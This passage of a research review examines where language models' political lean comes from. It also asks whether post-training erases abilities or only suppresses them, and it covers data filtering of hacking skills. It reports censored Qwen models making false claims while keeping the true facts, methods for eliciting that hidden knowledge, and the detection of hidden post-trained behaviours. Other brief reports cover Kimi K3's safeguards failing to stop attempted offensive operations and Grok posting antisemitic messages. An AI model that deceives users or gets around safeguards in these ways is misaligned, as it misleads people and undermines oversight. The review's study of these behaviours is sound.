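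The researchers then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state, protecting the environment and restricting migration. A language model judged whether documents in the data supported or opposed each policy. To measure the models' positions, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, including one about free childcare. They presented each statement in six wordings, including a negation and a reversal, with 12 different instructions, and collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. A model scores near 1 or −1 on an issue if it consistently takes the same side, and near 0 if it switches between sides.

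| Training data | Model | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation between data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | Olmo 3 base | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, late pretraining | Olmo 3 base | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | Falcon 2 | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining | Pythia | 2.6 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Olmo 3, SFT | Olmo 3 after SFT | 6.3 | 0.96 |
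| Olmo 3, DPO | Olmo 3 after DPO | 4.5 | 0.93 |

The average correlation was 0.88. The base Olmo 3 leaned the same way as its later versions, but less strongly. Its stances favoured more welfare, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed restrictive migration and free-market economics, although two of the eight were too weak to be statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model already exists after pretraining.

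### Do the findings conflict?

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The studies tested different models, including different generations of Falcon (2 and 3), and took their questions from different countries. Their scales also have different zero points. For Ceron and colleagues, zero means agreeing and disagreeing equally often, while Aldahoul and colleagues measure distance from US voters. A base model that mildly favours free childcare and environmental protection leans left on the European scale, but it could sit at the centre of the American one if many US voters favour similar policies. The choice of comparison group makes a big difference. Aldahoul and colleagues also asked 43 deployed models to vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions from the US Congress. The models that looked like strong Democrats in the voter survey came out as moderates on the main partisan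 scale when compared with real legislators.

The studies also measure different things. A correlation measures whether the issues that get more support in the data also get more support from the model, but not how strong that support is. Suppose a data set scores +0.4 on welfare and the environment and −0.4 on restrictive migration and free markets. A base model with scores of +0.1 and −0.1 would correlate perfectly with it, and so would an aligned model with scores of +0.9 and −0.9. Post-training could therefore make a lean nine times as strong without changing the correlation. The small rise from 0.91 in the base Olmo to 0.96 after fine-tuning is compatible with a large shift of the kind that Aldahoul and colleagues found.

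Inconsistent answers could also explain some of the gap. If a base model answers some questions at random, those answers cancel out and pull its score towards the centre. Post-training that only taught the model to answer consistently would then seem to create a lean. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a 2026 study of aligned models, found a left-libertarian tendency mainly in larger models, which respond to the statements more reliably.

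The order check limits how much random answering can explain. Two random choices between two options match half the time, so if at least 85% of a base model's answers stay the same when the order changes, at most 30% of them are random. That would shrink a lean by at most 30%, which is far too little to make a strong Democrat look like a centrist. But the check can't detect a model that says "Support" regardless of the order. Such a model would probably land near the centre if the survey mixed liberal and conservative proposals. Ceron and colleagues' negated and reversed statements guard better against this.

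Aldahoul and colleagues also report that post-training made the models' positions more consistent, which sounds like separate evidence. They count a conservative answer as +1 and a liberal one as −1 and use the variance of a model's answers as a measure of inconsistency. With this coding, the variance depends only on the share of liberal answers:

variance = 4 × (share liberal) × (share conservative)

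The median voter's 0.79 corresponds to about a 73/27 split, and the average deployed model's 0.60 to about an 82/18 split. A model that gives more liberal answers than conservative ones counts as "more consistent" if it gives even more liberal ones, whether or not its views fit together better. The result therefore mostly reflects the shift to the left.

Another possibility is that the base models did the task well. A base model that has to continue as an unspecified US voter may predict a typical one, so its most frequent answers would put it near the middle of the electorate. If so, the aligned model leans left because it no longer predicts the voter's answers and gives the assistant's own instead.

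A fairer comparison would avoid asking models questions. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied social stereotypes by checking to which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. This works equally well before and after a model has learned to follow instructions. In a small Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes formed within the first 7% of pretraining, and post-training changed it little. The result may not carry over to political lean, but the same method could compare base and aligned models' politics without depending on how well they answer survey questions.

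### What the correlation can't show

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish cause. One reason is that the pretraining data sets all resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own data set, and that data set correlates at 0.96 with a second one, the model must correlate with the second at about 0.77 or more, even if it was never trained on it. A high correlation therefore doesn't show which data gave the model its views. A common influence, such as the opinions of people who write a lot online, would produce the same pattern.

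Eight policy issues are also very few data points, so the true correlation for Falcon 2 could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.46 and 0.98. The issues aren't independent either. Most divide left from right, so a model that takes the left-wing side on nearly every issue will correlate strongly with any data set that does the same.

The comparison across stages also uses only Olmo 3. Its late pretraining included instruction data, so part of the base model's political lean may come from text written for post-training.

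### Changing the pretraining data

To establish cause, researchers have to change the training data and measure the effect on the model. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for pretraining in *State media control influences large language models*. They chose Llama 2 13B, whose training data included very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. They trained other copies on unscripted Chinese state-controlled news or on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy, and a version with no extra pretraining, the same fine-tuning on English instructions.

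The researchers asked the models 144 questions, in Chinese, about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the version that had no extra pretraining, where 50% would mean no difference. The other Chinese texts also raised the figure, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news denied that China was an autocracy and called it a democratic country, while the model trained on ordinary web pages called it an autocratic state.

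So pretraining text can produce a political lean that survives later fine-tuning, at least when the fine-tuning isn't about politics. The size of the effect in normal training is less certain. The model's training data included little other Chinese text, and the articles came late in training, when examples tend to have more influence. Commercial post-training is also far more extensive than a set of English instructions. Waight and colleagues did get similar results with Llama 3.1, and the effect was weaker but still present in other languages.

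There is indirect evidence that the same thing happens in commercial models. Waight and colleagues matched about 1.6% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public training set, to text that the state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share was almost 24%. The team also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, and translated the answers so that raters couldn't tell which was which. Raters found the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. Other differences between Chinese and English writing could contribute to this gap, which is why the experiment on Llama matters.

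### Changing the post-training data

Similar experiments show that post-training can create a lean too. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same base models on two popular fine-tuning sets, WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) and Alpaca (synthetic tasks and answers). They then asked the models open questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" and had GPT-4o classify the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

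Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised neutral answers by 1 point and support for immigration by 15, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning data. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's effect to GPT-3.5, which wrote the dataset's answers and tends to give neutral, refusal-like replies. Of these experiments, training on WildChat is the closest to refusal training, and it made the model more neutral rather than more left-wing.

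Preference tuning afterwards changed the model's positions less. The better and worse answers in a standard preference set usually take similar political positions, so training on them does little to shift the model's own. Bhatia and colleagues call the remaining changes minimal, but this seems too strong, since one variant of DPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. When they built a preference set in which the two answers took clearly different positions, preference tuning did reshape the model's positions.

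Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They trained three base models on mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers, in steps of 10%. On reworded versions of the training questions, the majority party's answers made up an even larger share of the models' answers than of the training data. The effect also spread to questions outside the training data, but it was smaller and levelled off once one party's answers exceeded about 70% of the training data.

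This helps explain how a moderate imbalance could turn into a strong lean. The 86% left-leaning share in Olmo 3's political fine-tuning documents is well within the range where Liu and colleagues found exaggeration. But their data consisted entirely of answers to opinion questions, whereas political documents make up less than 3% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, so the effect in real post-training is probably weaker. Training sequences that ended with reinforcement learning exaggerated the imbalance least, and letting the model reason before it answered largely removed the exaggeration, though not the lean itself.

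A lean can also outlast later training. Liu and colleagues gave Llama models with strong party preferences a second round of training on balanced data. Supervised fine-tuning brought them back to the middle, but DPO left them close to where they started. The formula for preference tuning predicts this, because answers with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities.

Fine-tuning data don't need to be political to give a model a political lean. When Liu and colleagues trained small models on a partisan model's answers to ordinary tasks, the small models acquired its party preference, although the tasks contained no explicit opinion questions. Rozado had suggested in 2024 that ChatGPT's lean might have spread this way to chatbots fine-tuned on its answers, but he doubted that this could explain the lean in all of them.

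### Reward models and annotators

The lean might also come from the people who judge answers during preference tuning. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models trained on standard preference data. The test used 13,855 pairs of statements, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic in each pair. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model would push a language model to the left, even if nobody intended it.

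A second experiment shows that a political lean can arise without biased annotators. Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using everyday and scientific facts. They started from base Pythia models of three sizes, used four data sets and removed the few political examples they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and data set, the resulting model still preferred left-leaning statements. The lean usually grew with model size. A simple program that learned only from short word sequences showed a similar pattern on just one of the data sets, so differences in wording probably don't explain most of the effect.

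Fulay and colleagues do not determine the cause. If the facts contain almost no politics, the base models may already have associated truth with left-leaning claims, perhaps because scientific facts about subjects such as climate change have become partisan. The association would then come from pretraining, and training for accuracy would turn it into a preference. This would also explain why a base model can look neutral in a survey and then lean left after training unrelated to politics. Alternatively, the test may be flawed, because GPT-3.5 wrote the statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing.

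The reward models' preference varied by topic. Both kinds favoured the left on climate, energy and labour unions, but the right on taxes. The deployed models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested showed a roughly similar pattern. Most were to the left of strong Democrats on climate, healthcare and government spending, but between the two parties on taxes, immigration and gun control.

None of this measures the annotators' own politics. Rozado thought the annotators' instructions or the prevailing culture might unintentionally introduce a lean, but testing this would require preference data labelled by people whose politics are known. Companies can also set rules for political neutrality, which would override some of what a reward model learned from annotators.

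### How forced-choice questions can create a lean

In the Political Compass Test, the best-known forced-choice test, respondents rate how strongly they agree with each of 62 statements and receive an economic and a social score, each between −10 and +10. Because they can't give a balanced answer, a slight preference can decide every response.

When free to answer as it likes, a model might give a balanced answer 90% of the time, a liberal one 6% of the time and a conservative one 4% of the time. If it may only answer "support" or "oppose", the liberal answer has a probability of 60%. Researchers often record only the most probable answer, which would make the model appear liberal on 100% of such questions. Each step is reasonable, but together they greatly exaggerate the preference. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Liu and colleagues found the same exaggeration of biased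 training data when they used the full probabilities.

Tam, who also studied the partisan structure inside an aligned model, argues that the test can't distinguish a model with liberal views from one whose default answers happen to match liberal positions on those questions. The default can depend on details that wouldn't affect a person. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues in which models changed their answers after a slight rewording, or when they could respond freely.

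Kamal and colleagues also fine-tuned four aligned models on political texts and on neutral ones. The neutral texts changed the models' social scores significantly in 15 of 16 cases, and the political texts did so in 13 of 16. Both kinds of text changed economic scores significantly in 11 of 16 cases. Almost any further training can therefore change a model's score on the test, so a difference between a base model and its aligned version doesn't prove that post-training contained political material. But random movement wouldn't explain why all of the deployed models in Aldahoul and colleagues' 2022 voter survey ended up on the Democratic side of the scale.

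Their results were also fairly stable across prompts. They compared answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average kappa was about 0.7 when they reworded the instruction and also when they left out the request to pretend to be a voter, so the lean doesn't depend on the role-play. Asking the models to answer "as an LLM" had the largest effect, because several then refused to take a position. The models that still answered most questions gave broadly the same answers, with an average kappa above 0.6. These averages cover only the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the questions under every wording, and the other ten may behave differently.

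The models that refused answer like Democrats when they play a voter but decline when they speak for themselves, so the prompt determined whether there was any lean to measure. The refusals are closer to what most users see, though neither result is wrong. According to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), more recent studies confirm a left lean but find that earlier tests overstated its size.

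A lean in survey answers may also have little effect in conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues had US voters discuss a policy issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, it moved people's attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with conversations without that instruction. They detected no persuasive effect when the model had no such instruction, and they could rule out any effect large enough to meet the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful one.

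## Does post-training erase what the base model could say, or only hold it back?

The evidence mostly suggests that post-training holds back what the base model could say rather than erasing it. An aligned Llama model that writes balanced text can still distinguish Republican from Democratic writing, and Chinese models that make false claims about the Tiananmen protests sometimes answer correctly. None of the studies shows that post-training erased an ability, although erasure would be much harder to prove than holding back. The studies measure post-training as a whole, so we can't separate the effect of refusal training from the rest.

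### What would count as erasure or suppression

Suppose a base model can write a rousing partisan speech and its aligned version never does. Post-training may have erased the ability, or only suppressed it by making other answers more probable. If the ability was erased, the aligned model should do no better than a model that never had it, whatever the prompt, and should have to learn it again from the beginning. A suppressed ability should be recoverable without teaching it to the model again.

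Suppression is much easier to demonstrate than erasure. One correct answer that is too specific to be a guess proves that the model still has the information. Erasure can't be proved by repeated failures, because a prompt nobody has tried might still work. The published evidence will therefore tend to favour suppression, even if some abilities do disappear.

The formula for preference tuning also implies suppression rather than erasure, because it never lowers the probability of an answer the base model could give to exactly zero. But a speechwriter can't use an answer that turns up once in a billion attempts, so the practical question is how much effort it takes to get the ability back.

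### Partisan structure inside an aligned Llama

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used a partisan voice that the aligned version didn't. To find out what had happened to that voice, Tam used probes, simple classifiers that each predict one property of a text from a model's activations. In an earlier study, she had trained a probe for each of the aligned model's 32 layers to predict whether a Republican or a Democrat had written a tweet, using 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress. Given one random tweet from each party, the layer 18 probe scored the Republican one higher 93.5% of the time.

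The probe's weights form an activation direction. To score a new text, one multiplies each of the 4,096 activations at layer 18 by its weight and adds up the results:

partisan score = activations · probe weights

Positive scores are on the Republican side. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets averaged −0.086. Tam then gave both versions of Llama her 84 unfinished sentences, which covered contested policies, historical events, science and everyday topics such as cooking.

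| Partisan score over 84 prompts | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |

Post-training reduced the spread of scores by more than two thirds and made the text more uniform. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that diversity programmes in the federal government were a good idea and required by law. The aligned model took no side on either issue. The base model's most extreme scores also matched its text, with 1.253 for the sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation and −0.500 for the one about the American Civil Liberties Union.

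However, Tam fitted the probe to the aligned model, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship, as she acknowledges. The Heritage score is about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet, which suggests that it is far outside the range of the probe's training data. The Heritage prompt alone accounts for more than a quarter of the variance in the base model's scores. Without it, the spread would be about 0.20, still nearly three times the aligned model's.

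Even the aligned model's scores don't measure its stance. They average twice the score of a typical Republican tweet, yet the text is balanced.

### Which features stop activating

Tam used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the scores consist of. This second neural network learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions, called features, chosen from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize. Her list had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at a time.

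She took the features that best separated the two parties and read the 30 tweets that activated each one most strongly. Five features had clear political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden, progressive legislation, or crime and inflation. The aligned model activated none of the five on any of the 84 prompts.

These features didn't activate often in the base model either, so the drop to zero began from a low level. The Biden feature activated on the sentence about the Heritage Foundation. A social justice feature activated on six prompts, but three of those were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car, so at least that feature isn't purely political.

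The other features changed more. Across all the prompts, the base model used 706 different features and the aligned model used 244. On an average prompt, the two models shared 18 of their 64 active features. On 83 of the 84 prompts, a feature for formal writing with numbered points and cited statistics contributed most to the aligned model's partisan score. Among the tweets that activated this feature most, 18 were by Republicans and two by Democrats. The probe can therefore score a balanced list of arguments as slightly Republican because of its style.

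This feature explains only a small part of the aligned model's average score of 0.169. A constant across prompts contributes 0.114, which Tam attributes to the average position of the congressional tweets. That position can't fully explain the constant, because the average tweet must score between −0.086 and 0.080.

The prompt format could explain some of the difference between the models. The aligned model often restarted the sentence instead of finishing it, which suggests that it received the prompts in a chat format. A chat format ends every prompt with the same markers, which could make the activations more alike whatever the topic. Running both models on the same text without the markers would show how much of the compression is due to post-training.

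### What happened when Tam pushed the models

Tam tested whether features that accompany partisan writing also influence it. She used steering, which here meant adding individual features to the activations at layer 18 while the models wrote. She tried two policy features, three style features and the whole partisan direction, each at five strengths on 12 prompts.

When she added the Biden feature at full strength, the base model called the diversity programmes "a joke". With the feature for progressive legislation, it called them a moral imperative. The aligned model described them neutrally in both cases. Neither feature changed either model's advice about steak. The Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, almost nine times the distance between the average Republican and Democratic tweet.

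Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure intact but cuts its causal link to the text. She points out that steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models. But this would be true of any two models, because adding a fixed set of numbers always changes the score by a fixed amount. The probe's accuracy in predicting party from the aligned model's own activations is better evidence that the structure is intact.

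Post-training weakened the link between structure and text but did not cut it. In the earlier study, pushing the aligned model along the whole partisan direction still changed what it wrote. The model sometimes reversed its stance or invented political authorities, and sometimes it moved in the opposite direction to the one expected. Since the push supplied no arguments or facts, post-training seems to have suppressed partisan writing in this model rather than erased it.

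This is one small model from 2024, and it was post-trained without reinforcement learning, which could affect the internal structure differently. Tam notes that Grok has a deliberately distinctive voice and presumably a different internal structure. A probe fitted to the base Llama would at least show whether the same partisan direction existed before post-training.

### Does post-training only select among existing abilities?

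If so much survives, post-training may teach a model little and mainly select which of its abilities it uses. Zhou and colleagues called this the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, after finding that 1,000 example answers were enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing the token probabilities of base models with those of their aligned versions.

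They first let the aligned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. Then they went through the answer one token at a time. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the aligned model had chosen. These are the results for Llama 2 on 1,000 prompts:

| Base model's ranking of the aligned model's token | Share of tokens |
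|---|---|
| First | 77.7% |
| Second or third | 14.5% |
| Fourth or lower | 7.8% |

The base model would usually have chosen the same informative words as the aligned model. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, for example, it would also have chosen "Chihuahua" and the details about the dog's weight. Its choices differed mostly on words such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", and more often near the beginning of an answer. Lin and colleagues found similar patterns in two other pairs of base and aligned models. They also found that base models given instructions and three sample exchanges in the prompt matched or outperformed the aligned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

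This is good evidence that an aligned model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. The token comparison is weaker evidence about what a model will write, because the base model is always given the aligned model's answer so far. After "I'm sorry", for example, the base Olmo refused even safe requests. The comparison would count nearly all the tokens of such a refusal as unchanged, even if the base model would have answered the question without that opening. Small differences also add up. If agreement were equally likely at every position, the two models would produce the same ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time.

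The words that change sometimes affect the substance of an answer as well as its style. "However" makes little difference to an answer about dogs, but in an answer about abortion it can introduce the opposing side. Changing a few words like this could turn advocacy into a balanced answer.

### Measuring how much fine-tuning contributes to an answer

A newer measure looks at the computation behind an answer and not only at its words. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, split the work of an aligned model into two parts. At every layer, they ran the same activations through the base model's version of the layer and through the aligned model's version. The base layer's output is the pretraining part, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning part. They added up each part over all layers, at the last token of the prompt, and compared the totals:

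tuning contribution = size of fine-tuning part / (size of pretraining part + size of fine-tuning part)

If the totals had sizes of 8 and 2, for example, the tuning contribution would be 0.2. The contribution was much lower for ordinary web text than for conversations with an assistant, as one would expect. The measure can also detect changes that comparing tokens would miss, because fine-tuning can alter a model's activations without immediately changing its next word.

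Nuti and colleagues then made the fine-tuning part larger or smaller while the model was running. Increasing it by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Adjusting it also improved results on some exam subjects by up to 5%. Fine-tuning therefore affects stated opinions and test performance as well as polite phrasing.

Nuti and colleagues take the increase in agreement as a sign that Christian beliefs are strongly represented in the fine-tuning data. This doesn't follow, because Kamal and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on neutral texts can shift a model's political test scores. A gain of at most 5% on exam subjects is also compatible with the view that knowledge comes from pretraining. A small fine-tuning part can still be important, because a small change in the activations could decide whether a model helps or refuses.

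The small overlap that Tam found between the two models' active features also counts against the idea that post-training is superficial. If post-training changed only a few words, the same prompt would probably activate mostly the same features in both models. The evidence is weaker because the prompt format may have differed between the models, and because Tam used a single list of features for both.

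The superficial alignment hypothesis makes two claims that need separate tests. The first is that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, which the token comparison supports well. The second is that post-training therefore changes only style. This is much less convincing, because a refusal or a balanced answer differs from advocacy in more than style. The hypothesis is also hard to refute without a definition of what a base model can already do, because it will produce almost any text given enough attempts. Setting a limit, such as 100 attempts, would make the claim testable.

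### Knowledge that Chinese models withhold

It is easier to check whether a model has lost historical facts than whether it has lost a tendency, such as partisan writing. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Chinese developers that train them to censor certain topics.

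The main test used two Qwen3 models from Alibaba and 90 questions on 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The researchers collected over 1,500 relevant facts from answers by GPT-4.1 mini and had another model verify them. They then asked each Qwen model every question ten times and counted how many of the facts it stated or contradicted.

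The models often refused, left out the main facts or made false claims. In one answer about Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 said the Chinese government had always protected them. Yet the models occasionally answered such questions correctly, with specific details they could hardly have guessed, so they must have learned this information in training and kept it.

The researchers could also bring out much more of it. Over ten answers per question, the smaller Qwen model normally revealed 26% of the facts, but 73% with the most effective method. None of the methods supplied any information about the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from the model, which meets the test for suppression. Three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, also gave considerably more truthful answers.

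The Qwen models could even recognize many of their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues had them judge whether their earlier answers were true, the models were nearly as accurate as GPT-4.1 mini. But when the researchers asked directly whether the last answer had been inaccurate, the smaller model reported problems more often after true answers than after false ones.

The figures don't measure how these models respond to questions about China in general, because Casademunt and colleagues began with 960 questions and kept those with the least accurate answers. They also favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones that the models always refused. The occasional correct answers therefore partly result from this selection, and the models may have less hidden knowledge about the questions they always refuse.

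It also isn't clear what happened to the remaining 27% of the facts. The smaller Qwen may never have learned them, post-training may have erased them, or the methods may have failed to bring them out. Asking the base model the same questions would help tell these possibilities apart. If it also stated only about 73% of the facts, there would be little reason to suspect erasure.

### Did Qwen's sensitivity arise in post-training?

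A model could also give false answers because it learned them in pretraining, as in Waight and colleagues' experiment with state-scripted news. A model trained on both official and independent accounts might reproduce either, even if it had no later training to hide the truth.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, provide evidence that post-training changed how Qwen processes these topics. They trained a reference model from the same family to reproduce the activations of Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary prompts, then compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts. The reference model had learned to imitate Qwen's normal behaviour, so a large remaining difference on a topic suggests that Qwen does something unusual there.

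For prompts about sensitive Chinese politics, the difference between the base and post-trained Qwen models was 5.0 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts on one measure and 4.3 on another. A difference 1.6 standard deviations above the average would be enough to reach the top 5%. As a control, the researchers compared a base Llama 2 with its aligned version and found no such increase. This suggests that the effect is specific to Qwen's post-training rather than a normal result of post-training.

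The effect was modest, however. A DeepSeek model scored only 0.9 and 1.8 on the two measures, while models with deliberately hidden behaviours scored between 7 and 205 on the first. We should also expect some difference between any two models with separate post-training, because they handle refusals differently. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that their comparison cannot show whether a developer installed the behaviour on purpose.

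The method also compares activations before the model has written anything, so it can't distinguish withheld facts from erased ones. The study of Qwen3 addresses this limitation, although it tested a later generation of the model. Together, the results suggest that Qwen learned many of the facts in pretraining and that post-training made it less likely to state them. Some of the falsehoods may still have come from pretraining.

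Casademunt and colleagues report another result that fits either origin. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs made far fewer false claims about the sensitive topics than R1 did. Llama's pretraining may have contained better information, or the R1 outputs may not have covered these topics.

### Keeping an ability from forming

Data filtering aims to keep a model from learning abilities that would otherwise have to be suppressed, so that later users can't bring them out. This matters especially for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall them once people have downloaded them.

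Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, used this approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Refusals had done little to limit the hacking abilities of the previous model, Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in tests by British and American government evaluators. K3 was less capable than the best American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and the strongest American model completed 28.5.

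Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training compute. According to the company's account, as summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's hacking ability rose steadily as post-training grew, although Moonshot hadn't set out to train it. The company traced the increase to security material in reinforcement learning and in mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more selected data. It removed this material from both stages but kept the general programming tasks.

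Moonshot also trained a version without the data filtering, making this a rare direct test of that method in a leading open model. Both versions had three attempts at each task in an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of K3 and a competitor for comparison.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
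|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed (released version) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, since someone who understands a program well can often find its weaknesses.

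The filtering also didn't apply to K3's original pretraining, so K3.1 Pro began with whatever K3 had already learned about security. The experiment shows how much a model gains from additional security training, but not what would happen if a developer excluded the subject from the start. Filtering the original pretraining data could have a larger effect, though general programming skill would still contribute to a model's security ability.

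The same figures are evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis. Without the removal, training after K3's release raised the score from 33.3% to 90.5%, which is hard to describe as a change of style. But K3 may already have had the ability and used it unreliably. If K3 also had three attempts, and all tasks were equally hard for it, about 18 attempts would raise its score to 90.5%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so K3 would probably fail some however often it tried. Giving K3 more attempts would show how much of the ability was new.

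Unlike the facts that Qwen withholds, the missing 9.5 points may not be recoverable with a prompt, because the released version seems never to have acquired that part of the skill. Someone could still train it into the downloaded model, and the amount of training required would be a good measure of how much protection the filtering provides. According to Maier, Moonshot wanted only to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with an open model, and it considered the released version acceptable because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still ahead of it.

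## Who decides how an aligned model should answer contested questions?

The company that trains the model makes most of these decisions. Developers write down how they want a model to handle politics, train it to follow those rules and usually test the result themselves. Governments also influence these decisions. China requires approval before a company can offer a chatbot to the public, and the United States sets conditions on the models that federal agencies buy. Nearly all the evidence here concerns finished products, so it reflects post-training as a whole, and often a system prompt too, rather than refusal training alone.

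### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Each rule has a level that determines who can change it. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two of the political rules, to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, at user level, so the person in the conversation can override them. A rule against helping with targeted political manipulation ranks higher, so users can't override it.

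OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts five behaviours as political bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of an issue that has several legitimate ones, and refusing a political request without a valid reason.

Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, which Anthropic uses at various stages of training, partly to generate training data. The two companies' rules are similar:

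| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People reasonably disagree | Cover the legitimate viewpoints | Represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus |
| The facts are clear | Disagreeing with the user about facts isn't bias | Stay accurate and comprehensive, even on sensitive topics |
| The model's own opinion | Stating one counts as bias | Generally don't offer one unasked |
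| One-sided text on request | Allowed | Make the best case for most viewpoints |

Anthropic's rule on opinions doesn't specify what Claude should do when someone asks for one. One character trait the company trains for fills this gap by having Claude discuss perspectives on topics such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. Another trait, which according to Anthropic has Claude avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising, is harder to reconcile with the constitution. Making the best case for a viewpoint is also a way to alter people's views, and Anthropic's own test includes requests for persuasive essays and counts refusals against the model. A campaign speechwriter can't tell from these texts which principle Claude will follow.

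Operators, Anthropic's term for businesses that build products on Claude, can change its political defaults within limits. A partisan magazine could therefore offer its readers a partisan Claude that uses the same trained model as everyone else's.

Other large developers have published less detailed rules. Google also wants its Gemini app to give several points of view on divisive topics unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to articulate both sides. In July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X.

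Both detailed rulebooks depend on whether a question has "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", in OpenAI's wording, or lacks consensus, in Anthropic's, but neither specifies which questions qualify. In training and testing, another language model usually decides by applying a rubric that the developer wrote.

### Government requirements

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public on the mainland. Providers have to uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power or harms national unity. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider also has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before launch, a requirement that in practice works as a licence.

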